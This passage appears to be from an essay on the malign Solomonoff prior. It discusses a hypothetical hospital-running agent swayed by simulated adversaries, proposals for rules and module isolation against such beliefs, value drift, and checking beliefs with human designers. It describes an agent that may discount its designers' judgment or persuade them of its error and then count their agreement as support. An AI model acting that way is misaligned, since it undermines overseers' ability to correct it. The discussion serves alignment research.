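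However, the agent can't just treat these marks as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. Suppose it shows the forecast to the designers and they object. The ordinary hypothesis and the malign one gave that objection the same probability, because the malign one's simulators copy the designers' behaviour faithfully and plan to ruin the hospital afterwards. The hypotheses' relative weights therefore don't change. The objection can make a difference only if the agent has a rule against acting on beliefs that fail the test, whatever their weight. Designers would have to install that rule and prevent the agent from removing it.

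A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* proposes a rule of this kind for the parts of an agent. The commenter argues that logical reasoning can be malign because it can involve working out what hostile agents would say and how they would make it persuasive. One part of an agent may need to do this, but the commenter thinks the design should keep the results away from other parts that they might influence badly. In the hospital, a forecasting module could model the simulators in full, while the payment module would never receive predictions that depended on the simulators' wishes. Someone would still have to decide which predictions those are, and the filters on simulation hypotheses failed because of the same difficulty.

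Another commenter points out that people disagree with one another, and with themselves, about what counts as legitimate. Agents that start from slightly different versions of the idea might each improve it step by step and end up with very different ones. An agent could then move away from what its designers wanted without anyone manipulating it.

### Checking beliefs against other people

People also encounter strange arguments, but they rarely act on behalf of beings in another universe. A commenter on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses this to pose a dilemma to Kosoy. If Kosoy would side with the simulators after enough reflection, it is odd to call them attackers. If Kosoy would not, an AI with humanlike priors should also be able to resist them.

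Kosoy's story about the wizards suggests why people seem to resist malign hypotheses. Most people, like the milkmaid in the story, have little reason to suspect simulators, and they may resist only because nobody has much to gain by simulating them. If so, their resistance would not carry over to an AI with human priors and a great deal of power.

People also have habits that protect them even when they don't analyze the argument. One reader of Christiano's work on priors thinks people dismiss the idea that the world is a dream mainly because they distrust anything a mystic or someone on drugs might say. More importantly, people talk to each other. Someone who becomes convinced that they must give a stranger all their money will usually mention it to a friend, who has different memories and weaknesses and will probably object.

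Outside correction works only to the extent that the people involved make different mistakes. Suppose ten people each have a 10 percent chance of falling for a certain argument. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten fall for it is one in ten billion. If the hospital agent consults nine copies of itself, or nine other agents with the same prior and the same information, the chance that all ten fall for it is still 10 percent. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since people share an evolutionary history and often a culture, but no two people have the same brain.

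The comparison also assumes that the friend is roughly as competent as the person with the strange belief. An adult with an unusual medical theory has good reason to listen to another adult, but less reason to listen to a small child. An agent that understands physics and computation far better than its designers may correctly regard them as poor judges of whether it is in a simulation. It could still defer to them on other questions, such as what the hospital is for. But when the question is whether the agent's own prior is misleading it, it is unclear whether the designers' better vantage point outweighs the agent's better understanding.

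Consultation can also spread the error to the designers. To ask for advice, the agent has to explain why it expects ruin, so the designers hear the simulators' case from an agent that reasons much better than they do. If the agent persuades them, it will count their agreement as independent support, even though they got the belief from the agent.
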